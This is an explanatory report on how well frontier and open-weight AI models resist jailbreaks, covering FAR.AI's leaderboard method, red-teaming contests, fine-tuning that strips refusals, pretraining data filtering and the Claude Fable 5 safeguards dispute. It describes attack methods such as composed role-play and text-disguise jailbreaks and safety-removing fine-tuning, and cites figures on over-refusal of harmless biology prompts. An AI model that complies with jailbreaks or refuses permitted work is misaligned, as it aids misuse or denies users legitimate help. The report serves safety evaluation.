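The testers prepared 360 requests that a model should refuse, with 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half ask for technical details that have little legitimate use, without mentioning a purpose, and outside experts reviewed these. The other half make a harmful purpose clear. When FAR.AI asked the four models to label the requests, they labelled nearly all of them as harmful or blocked them, so a model that later complied was usually answering a request it had already flagged.

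To create the attacks, the researchers broke known jailbreaks into 67 components, such as role-play framings and ways of disguising text. Most of these components came from published papers, code repositories and online forums. A program combined them at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer designed 500 more by hand. The test covered a tiny fraction of the more than 100 million valid combinations.

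Trying every attack on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI used a three-stage screen for each model and domain. An attack first had to succeed on at least four of eight requests, then on at least half of 24 new ones. FAR.AI tried the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in the domain and called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of them. An attack with a 75% success rate has about a 97% chance of passing the first stage, so the screen probably discarded few universal jailbreaks.

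| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The expert's attacks were far more likely than random ones to be universal in at least one domain. The share rose from about 6% to 77% for Grok and from about 2% to 46% for Gemini. The domains where random attacks did best were also the ones where expert attacks did best (a rank correlation of 0.93), so the expert mostly exploited the same weak points as the random search.

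The models differed much less when nobody attacked them. FAR.AI sent each of the 360 requests ten times in plain words. Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of them, Gemini and Sol to one each, and Fable 5 to none.

Results for older versions suggest that the differences between companies had lasted at least one model generation. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had no universal jailbreaks in the test. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, had improved in biology, where the expert's attacks included 10 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more.

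### Where the dollar figures come from

The $58 and $278 are averages, which FAR.AI calculated by dividing what it spent on queries in the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This implies that it spent about $3,700 in total on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, however, and ten variations on one trick expose a model less than ten different tricks do. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled an attacker who picks attacks at random and tests each on eight requests. If an attack works on at least half of them, the attacker tests it on about 100 to make sure it is reliable. The expected cost is roughly

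price per attempt × attacks tried before one works × attempts per attack,

and the researchers adjust it upwards when the successful attacks resemble one another. On this method, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. The figures exclude biology, where the random search found none for either model.

The two methods rank the models in the same order but rank the domains differently. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of breaking Grok's cyber safeguards at $24, which makes cyber Grok's weakest domain. By the second method, cyber costs $206 to break, the most of Grok's four broken domains. This may be because many of Grok's cyber jailbreaks were variations on the same idea.

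When testing finds no universal jailbreaks in a model, the cost of finding one can't be calculated by dividing by the number found. Timm and colleagues instead use the highest success rate consistent with 1,000 failures, about 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker drawing from the same pool would need to try at least 333 candidates on average. Multiplying 333 by the cost of testing each one gives the lower bound of about $14,200.

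That bound depends on how long FAR.AI searched as well as on how strong the model is. Ten times as many failed attacks would have raised it roughly tenfold, with no change in the safeguards. It bounds the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less, and it does not apply to other kinds of attack. The dollar figures exclude the cost of building FAR.AI's toolkit and replacing banned accounts.

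### How much the limits matter

Three AI graders scored each answer for compliance, relevance and the amount of expected harmful content. An attempt counted as successful only if it passed all three. FAR.AI's red-teamers checked 600 answers by hand and agreed with the graders on 89.0% of them. The graders wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

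The published counts are therefore probably too low. At those error rates, an attack that truly worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% (0.90 × 0.764 + 0.10 × 0.023), below the 75% threshold. In biology the graders missed a third of the successes, so even a perfect attack would score about 67% on average. These misses may help explain why the random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models. They can't be the whole explanation, since 10 of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.3 passed the same threshold. Attacks that work very well may produce fuller answers, which graders are less likely to miss.

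The check provides little evidence about how often the graders miss successful jailbreaks on the strongest models, because the red-teamers found none in the 200 answers they reviewed from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

The graders also didn't check whether the harmful instructions were correct. Timm and colleagues argue that checking would not change the ranking, because the gap between the models is so large. They also cite recent research in which jailbroken frontier models kept most of their abilities. Their argument is reasonable for a comparison between models.

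The most serious limit is that all 1,500 attacks were static. FAR.AI fixed each one in advance, including any follow-up messages, so none changed in response to the model. It left out adaptive attacks because searching against a live model costs much more. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where static attacks stop making progress. The results therefore probably overstate the protection of Fable 5 and Sol more than that of Grok and Gemini.

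Other evidence from 2026 supports that suspicion. In *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, Vivek (2026) reports that researchers got past major chatbots' biological safeguards through persistent conversation. In *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, Brinsa (2026) describes covert tests by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all refused at first, then gave information that the office judged viable for planning attacks. Four tests can't establish a failure rate, but they show that chatbots from the two stronger companies could also fail.

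Cisco (2026) compared the success rates of attacks made in a single message with those of attacks made over a longer conversation. The two rates differed by 55 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, and by 35 points in the opposite direction for Amazon's Nova Lite. Cisco concludes that a model's resistance to single messages does not predict its resistance over several turns, and notes that widely used benchmarks, including AILuminate from the industry consortium MLCommons, test only single messages.

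FAR.AI's results are therefore much better evidence that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were weak than that the other two were strong.

### A minimum standard

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with the leaderboard, has the same asymmetry. A model meets the standard if no known or easily found jailbreak of the listed types can reliably get it to help with weapons of mass casualty or cyberattacks. FAR.AI set the standard at the level other developers already achieve with publicly described defences. These include filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring the model's reasoning and activations, and training the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's.

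A developer that fails the standard has not fixed a weakness that its competitors have fixed. One that passes may still be vulnerable to adaptive attacks, to methods not on the list, or in areas outside weapons and hacking.

FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the AI systems they buy to meet the standard, or use it to decide which models need closer testing. But developers could pass by training against the listed attacks, without making their models much harder to break in other ways. FAR.AI plans to revise the list over time, and adding adaptive attacks would make it harder to pass with such narrow training.

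SpaceXAI did not respond to a journalist's request for comment. Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, said the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, because jailbreaks differ in severity. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading each jailbreak by how much capability it gives the attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to deploy. Shah's objection is partly fair, because FAR.AI's test did not measure the gain in capability, though it provides a lot of evidence about how widely its jailbreaks work and how cheaply an attacker can find them. Even so, an attack that works on three quarters of a set of weapons requests is hard to dismiss as minor.

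### What newer models show

Public red-teaming competitions partly fill the gap left by static tests. NIST argues that security tests have to keep changing because real attackers keep finding new methods and tailor them to particular targets. Contestants can do the same. The security company Gray Swan has run 19 of these competitions since September 2024, covering 147 models, and paid more than $1 million in prizes. Contestants don't know which model they are attacking, so a company's reputation can't influence their efforts.

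Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that in its contest of 16 to 27 November 2026, attackers broke GPT-6.1 Terra on 0.3% of attempts and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL on 11.4%, a 38-fold difference among 24 models. Attackers' skill also varied widely. In competition data covering 26 models, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, but only 1,179 of them, about one in four, broke a model, and they averaged 133 breaks each.

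Gray Swan uses attacks from the contests in its own benchmarks, which include both single messages and longer conversations. Its results for three models released in November 2026 give the chance that one attempt succeeds:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |

Google's model was still two to four times weaker than OpenAI's, but this gap was far smaller than the one on FAR.AI's measure. Gray Swan counts every harmful answer, while FAR.AI counts only universal jailbreaks, which work across most of a domain. A model with no universal jailbreaks can therefore still give dangerous answers fairly often. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 10 attempts to get answers about biological weapons would have about a 25% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra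 and 47% against Neon.

The only newer figures for Grok here come from F5 Labs, a security vendor. On its security index, Grok 4.3 scored 16.25 in July, compared with 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5 (F5 Labs, 2026). A later ranking, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, puts Grok 4.7 at 93.31 and Sonnet 5 at 98.00. If the index is a good guide, SpaceXAI closed most of the gap within months, which would fit FAR.AI's view that the weaknesses were fixable with existing methods. But the index does not measure universal jailbreaks, and Sonnet 5's own score rose by about five points between the two rankings, so the index can't show whether Grok 4.7 would pass FAR.AI's test.

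Company rankings also depend on the attacks used. In a test by another vendor, 0DIN, GPT-5.4 did worst, failing on 36% of 1,385 attacks, while Grok 4.20 failed on 34%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In FAR.AI's test, by contrast, the newer models from OpenAI and xAI were at opposite ends of the ranking.

### Some harms get more protection than others

FAR.AI recorded how often each company's system blocked a harmful request before the model wrote anything. The figures below are for the technical requests, made without a jailbreak.

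| Model | Biological | Chemical | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.6% | 2.8% | 19.9% | 5.6% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.2% | 2.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 80.6% | 38.9% | 2.8% | 0% | 0% |

All four companies blocked most biology requests at this stage, but only Anthropic and OpenAI did so for cyber requests, and only Anthropic did for explosives. This matches the jailbreak results for Grok and Gemini, which resisted random attack in biology but failed in every other domain. Sol doesn't fit the pattern because it blocked few chemical or explosives requests at this stage, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it in those domains. Its refusal training or later checks must have stopped the attacks.

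AISI had found similar unevenness when it measured how long experts took to break safeguards. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies reported five hours for safeguards against biological misuse and 10 minutes for those against other harmful content.

Protection is even less consistent outside weapons and hacking. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked models to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any such request without a jailbreak, which is in one way worse than being vulnerable to jailbreaks, because anyone can get the harmful output just by asking.

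A company whose models resist weapons requests can still have weak image safeguards. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Mindgard got sexual and violent images from both ChatGPT and Grok with one simple prompt that never explicitly asked for them. A buyer therefore can't judge ChatGPT's image safeguards by Sol's resistance to 1,500 attacks on its weapons and cyber safeguards.

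Comparisons between languages are much rarer. Bengio and colleagues found that chatbots are less safe in languages with little training data, which is a reason to expect large differences. Timm and colleagues recommend multilingual tests and include translation among their attack techniques, but they report results by model and domain, not by language. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro*, say that fragmented evaluation is partly why it is unclear whether safety is keeping up with ability. A company that serves mainly Swahili or Bengali speakers can't assume that the English-language rankings apply to its users.

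FAR.AI's leaderboard includes no legitimate requests, so it can't show how much of a model's protection comes from refusing too much. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) measures both protection and over-refusal in biology, using 542 expert-written prompts. Between 6 October and 5 November 2026, results for most of the models it tracked barely changed. But the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to about 57%, which still left more than four in ten unanswered. This change also shows that rankings can quickly go out of date, since a company can change its safeguards without releasing a new model.

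### Why one weak provider matters

FAR.AI argues that someone whose request one model refuses will probably try another, so an attacker pays only what it costs to get past the weakest safeguards available. In July 2026, the lowest cost among the four models tested was $58, for SpaceXAI's model. If SpaceXAI had matched Anthropic and OpenAI, the lowest cost would have risen only to $278, for Gemini. Further work by Anthropic or OpenAI would not have raised it.

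How much this matters depends on how many people switch chatbots after a refusal. Suppose 1,000 people want dangerous help and start evenly spread across four chatbots, two that always refuse and two that always comply. If nobody switches, 500 of them succeed. If 30% of those who are refused keep looking until they find one that complies, 650 succeed. If one of the two weak companies then fixes its safeguards, the number falls to 475. But if everyone is willing to switch, all 1,000 still succeed after that fix, and the number falls only when the last weak company fixes its safeguards too.

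Real attackers fall somewhere in between. An impulsive person may use only the chatbot already on their phone, while a terrorist group with months to plan can open accounts with many companies. Each failed attempt gives a company a chance to notice the attacker, but a ban does little if other companies never hear about it. Strong safeguards at individual companies are therefore most useful against casual or impatient attackers, but stopping determined ones depends more on all companies meeting a minimum standard.

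Attackers gain from switching to the least protected model only if it is capable enough to help them. If only the best-protected models can guide a novice through a difficult step, a less capable model is a poor substitute, even when jailbroken. That is the best reason for a leading company to keep strengthening its safeguards while its competitors lag. In July, though, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were their makers' flagship models, so attackers who switched to them did not have to settle for an obsolete system.

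In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of *The Cognitive Revolution* podcast, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, says he doubted for years that defences could work. He now thinks careful deployment can contain the worst misuse, partly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards have held up so well. His optimism depends on other companies adopting similar defences, and four American companies are only part of the market. *Security Stress Test* (2026), another FAR.AI evaluation, found that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. One public jailbreak, written for the model's predecessor, still worked unchanged. FAR.AI also used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to draft harmful requests for its leaderboard.

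## Can models that anyone can download be safeguarded?

FAR.AI used jailbreaks to get past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards, but a determined user wouldn't need jailbreaks. The model is open-weight, so users can change the parameters, or weights, of their own copy.

Releasing the weights removes most of the safeguards that protect a closed model, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Filters become optional, and users' conversations never reach the developer, so it can't spot a suspicious pattern or ban an account. The developer also can't take back a faulty release. When outside testers found in 2025 that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company went back to an earlier version. It couldn't do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download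 more than 3 million times a month.

Refusal training remains in a downloaded model because it is part of the weights. But users can undo it with fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Some share the modified models, so an attacker may not need technical skill. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

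### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

An unmodified copy may still refuse harmful requests. In September 2025, CAISI compared three open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the DeepSeek model CAISI judged most secure, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek's models answered 95% to 100% of requests about phishing, malware and other restricted uses, while the American models answered 5% to 12%.

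CAISI's next two reports did not cover jailbreaks. The first tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking for ability and censorship in late 2025, and the second, CAISI (2026), measured only the abilities of DeepSeek V4 Pro. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* partly fills this gap. V4 Pro refused every harmful request that FAR.AI made directly, but its refusals failed almost completely under jailbreaks.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, describes a more careful test. CAISI wrote 30 hacking requests, each with a clearly malicious purpose. It tested each model on them first without a jailbreak, then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times, and the best jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. But with only 30 requests, a model could refuse every one and still have a true failure rate of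 nearly 10%.

GLM-5.2 refused much less often when the request didn't sound malicious. CAISI gave it 10 tasks that involved writing working exploits for software flaws, and it never refused. The model seems to have learned to refuse based more on a request's stated purpose than on the work itself. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the American ones.

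The latest assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), also from July, includes no jailbreak rates. The testers asked Moonshot's Kimi K3 to develop exploits and attack a simulated company network, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

### Are the comparisons fair?

In the GLM-5.2 tests, CAISI ran the American closed models with their public filters on and the Chinese models with no filters. That matches what a user of each would face, since people who host a model privately don't have to add a filter. But the comparison can't show whose refusal training is better. The tests also can't show how safe the Chinese companies' own chat services are, because CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers.

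The 2025 comparison included one American open-weight model, gpt-oss. If its result lay within TechRepublic's range of 5% to 12%, refusal training alone can resist a common jailbreak fairly well, and a lack of filters doesn't explain DeepSeek's 94%.

The choice of American companies may also have affected the result. All the American models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and in July 2026 those companies' newer models withstood FAR.AI's attacks, while those from Google and SpaceXAI did not. A comparison with SpaceXAI's Grok might have shown a much smaller difference between the two countries.

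CAISI also had a political reason to find a large gap. It evaluated DeepSeek under President Trump's AI plan, and the commerce secretary used the results to declare that "American AI dominates". I don't think this motive explains the results, because CAISI later reported that GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, refused most malicious requests. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an opinion article by a former State Department official, makes the opposite complaint, that testers have scrutinised American models but not Chinese ones.

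All these figures probably understate the risk from open-weight models. CAISI calls its results a lower bound because it tested only what users can get by prompting and left the refusal training in place.

### Training that resists tampering

Some researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove or suppressed knowledge harder to restore. One method, TAR, simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the model's weights so that such fine-tuning works less well. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented TAR as the first method to withstand the researchers' own rigorous red-teaming.

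Later tests were much less favourable. Two teams cited in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues left TAR out of their own comparison because it was expensive and delicate.

The same thing has happened to other defences. Their inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best result confirmed by outside attackers is only several hundred steps. The inventors had chosen different attacks and measures of harm, and a defence can look strong if its inventor happens to test it against attack settings it handles well.

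Hossain and colleagues therefore searched for the settings that worked best against each model. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, with 40 trials for each pairing, or up to 360 per model.

Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, including five with special defences, one of which was TAR. The researchers graded answers with StrongREJECT, on a scale from 0 to 1, and every model scored above 0.74 under the most effective attack against it. They counted only attacks that lowered a model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%, which excluded models that had become compliant but useless. Because StrongREJECT ignores correctness, the scores show that the models stopped refusing but not how much dangerous help they could still give.

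### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

The main technical hope is to remove dangerous material before training, because a model can't reveal what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. Their strongest filter deleted any document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats, which removed about 8% of the documents. A less strict version passed flagged documents to a classifier during the last stage of training to keep the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

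The researchers tested the models with questions on biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. They had to discard or rewrite many of the questions because a test-taker who always picked the longest of the four answers would have scored 46%. The filtered models scored far lower than an unfiltered one on the remaining questions, with no visible loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

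Filtering also withstood fine-tuning for much longer than earlier methods. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant text, whereas attackers had usually undone other defences within several hundred steps. Even fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly weakened circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Those articles had no such effect on the filtered models, presumably because the models had little hidden knowledge to recover.

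The filter failed when the prompt contained the information removed from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and models trained on the filtered data answered well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

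O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find such a passage could read it without the model's help. This argument is good for a single fact but weaker for a long project, where much of the work is combining many papers and troubleshooting. A model connected to a search tool could do more of that work.

### What the 2026 experiments add

The 10,000 fine-tuning steps that the *Deep Ignorance* filter resisted are cheap to run. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filter would cost less than $100. A run of that length takes about 10 hours on a single H200 chip and costs about $50. If the cost rose in proportion to a model's size, the same run on a model with a trillion parameters would cost about $7,000. The attacker would also need suitable text and some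 skill, which may be harder to get than the computing time.

Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models with up to 3 billion parameters. AISI reported that filtering was effective and selective in this experiment. The largest models became clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, though most of the loss came from a single family of viruses. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for about $80 at most. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that the filtered biology model Evo 2 still held enough internal information, without any fine-tuning, to predict mutation effects about as well as an unfiltered model.

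More precise filters could remove more dangerous knowledge while doing less damage to a model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. An unfiltered model could have matched their largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were filtered instead, the figure was about 1/30. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging because the models that matter most are far larger than these.

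Developers can also train a model to do worse on the removed material. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical documents, then regularly used some of them during training to worsen the model's predictions of medical text. Their 1-billion-parameter model needed about 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning to match an unfiltered one on medical text, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. This was a 20-fold improvement, up from threefold on their smallest model. But 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the tokens used to train the model originally.

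Glarou and Jaggi's results are also a reason to be cautious about the factor of 7,000. In their largest test, a model with token-level filtering needed only about twice as much fine-tuning to recover as one with document filtering. So a model can start out knowing very little about a subject and still learn it quickly.

Filtering is unlikely to work against every kind of harm. Casper and colleagues conclude that it works best when developers remove a whole field of science, and poorly against toxic language or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. They consider it an open question whether filtering can separate attack from defence in cybersecurity, where both rely on much of the same knowledge. Filtering may therefore offer little help for models such as Kimi K3, whose hacking ability is the immediate concern.

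### What developers test and disclose

A developer can't fix an open-weight model after release, so testing before release matters more than it does for a closed model. The most useful test uses a copy whose safeguards the developer has removed, because attackers will make such copies. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found nothing in public disclosures to suggest that leading open-weight developers were running such tests rigorously.

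In August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous its downloadable model gpt-oss could become if an attacker retrained it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained the model to stop refusing, then to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The test assumed an attacker with expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. On one set of biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat human experts. The retrained model did worse than experts on other tasks, such as finding errors in laboratory protocols.

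Overall, the retrained model was less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk threshold. The retrained model was only slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models. OpenAI treated this small marginal risk as a reason to release gpt-oss. The argument is reasonable for a single model, but it can justify a long series of small increases in capability. If each of ten releases were 3% more capable than the last, the tenth would be about 34% more capable than the model before the first release.

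The gpt-oss test also shows that it matters how much data is filtered out. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half, yet gpt-oss was about as good at biology as would be expected from its general ability. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving the data on a subject is much milder than removing it. But it means that a developer's claim to have "filtered" its data is hard to evaluate without knowing how much was removed.

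Chinese developers have disclosed less. CAISI notes that Z.ai published no results of its own on GLM-5.2's hacking ability or safeguards. According to NVIDIA's page for Kimi K3, Moonshot has not said what data it used for the model, so outsiders can't tell whether it removed any dangerous data. Practices can change between releases, and none of this shows how well the makers of newer open-weight models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, Mistral Large 4 and Amazon's Ergo, tested them for misuse.

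### What a few months' lead is worth

If an open-weight model soon matches a closed one, people who can't get past the closed model's safeguards need only wait for the open-weight one. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 had about the same overall ability as a closed model released six months earlier, and the same hacking ability as one released four months earlier. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, although the tests DeepSeek chose suggested a gap of two months.

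The lead can be larger on the hardest tasks, as the July tests of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI show:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed US models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step simulated network attack | 17 steps | 28.5 steps |
| Complete attacks in 10 attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |
| Software flaws, out of 41, that the model could exploit to run any code it chose | 0 | 20 on average |

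Someone who wanted the most dangerous help in July therefore still had a good reason to try to get past a closed model's safeguards, so those safeguards still mattered. But Kimi K3 completed one full attack, and the testers concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gives it a way in. Safeguards on closed models can't stop people from using Kimi K3 to do this.

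The value of closed models' lead over open-weight models depends on whether an ability stays dangerous once it is common. In cybersecurity, defenders with a better model may find and fix the flaws that last year's model can exploit, so staying ahead has lasting value. In biology, if some level of help is enough for a novice to make a weapon, an open-weight model that reaches that level remains dangerous however good the closed models become. If it arrives six months after the first closed model with the same ability, perfect safeguards on closed models would keep that ability from novices for only 10% of the five years after the closed model's release. The benefit could last longer if governments used those six months to prepare, which is the purpose of AISI's adaptation buffer.

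Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, may also be helping open models catch up with closed ones. Just Security reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House official, has accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 partly by distilling Anthropic's Fable 5. If he is right, how long closed models stay ahead depends partly on how well their developers can detect and stop such copying.

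Many people use open-weight models through cloud companies instead of running their own copies, and those companies can add filters and ban accounts. This would not stop an attacker with suitable hardware, but it could stop many casual ones. It is also more practical than banning the models, since a ban can't recall copies already downloaded. For now, cloud companies may not even test the models they host. Microsoft says in documentation quoted by Just Security that it has not evaluated models it doesn't sell directly, which include the Chinese open-weight ones, and that it leaves safety testing to the customer.

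## Why did evaluators disagree about Claude Fable 5?

In June 2026, Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 for every user three days after launch, an option that developers of open-weight models lack. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past the model's safeguards, and the US government had responded with export controls. Anthropic thought the finding was minor and said the safeguards were the strongest it had applied to any model. Other verdicts on Fable 5 ranged from "extraordinarily strong" to "reliably breakable", largely because the evaluators counted different things as failures.

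### From launch to shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Mythos 5, which had its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to a small group of vetted organisations that defend important software. Fable 5, for everyone else, had the same weights but came with new filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by distillation. When a filter was triggered, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It admitted that the filters would catch some harmless requests, but accepted this so that it could release the model sooner.

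A hacker soon claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with a prompt. Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

The government's order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June and required Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

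Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the government's letter did not explain the national security concern in detail, and that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. US officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could circumvent. Anthropic replied that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so withdrawing models over such jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers.

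More than 100 security professionals signed an open letter opposing the controls, but their opposition does not show how well the filters worked.

### What testers found before the launch

Anthropic had collected many test results by then. Most of the details below come from its system card, as reported in SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*.

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
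| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns per task | Succeeded on 5.4% of tasks, against 56.6% for Opus 4.8 |
| Public bounty | About 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two jailbreaks for specific, simpler tasks |
| Private bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| 10a Labs | 20 hours | Failed to get ransomware |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days | Exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser |
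| Unnamed partner | 30 public jailbreak techniques | No harmful answers to single messages |
| AISI | About two days | A jailbreak for single questions, extended to some multi-step actions |

In two of these tests, 10a Labs and Trajectory Labs attacked Opus 4.8 behind Fable 5's filters rather than Fable 5 itself. Anthropic says Trajectory Labs got past an earlier version of the filters. The automated attacker's tasks were mostly simple, and some involved nothing harder than encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of its production system on more complex, realistic tasks.

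Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) also reports how the filters performed when nobody tried to evade them. In one test, the model had to build working exploits for known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The filters flagged 407 of 410 runs (over 99%), after an average of 27 turns. That is a good detection rate, but the delay shows that a filter may need to process a lot of an agent's work before it can identify the work's purpose.

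AISI's specialists made more progress in two days than the public bounty's participants reported in the whole contest, so the bounty provides weaker evidence than its 1,000 hours might suggest.

### How close did AISI get?

AISI attacked the final launch version. Within a few hours, it had a jailbreak that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days, it had extended the jailbreak to malicious actions that took an agent several steps, but it had not got the model to complete a long attack from start to finish.

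AISI described these as interim results from a compressed test. It also had to adapt its methods substantially for long agent tasks, so it warned against comparing Fable 5 with other models by how long their safeguards took to break. Fable 5's safeguards were therefore not necessarily weaker than those of the model that took seven hours to break in AISI's earlier biology test.

Anthropic said in its launch post that outside testers had found no universal jailbreak "on long-form agentic tasks so far", and that AISI had made progress towards one. Three days later, in its response to the export controls, Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, without the qualification about long tasks or any mention of AISI's progress. This was still true by Anthropic's definition, but a reader who saw only the later claim would have thought the safeguards had done better against AISI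 than they had.

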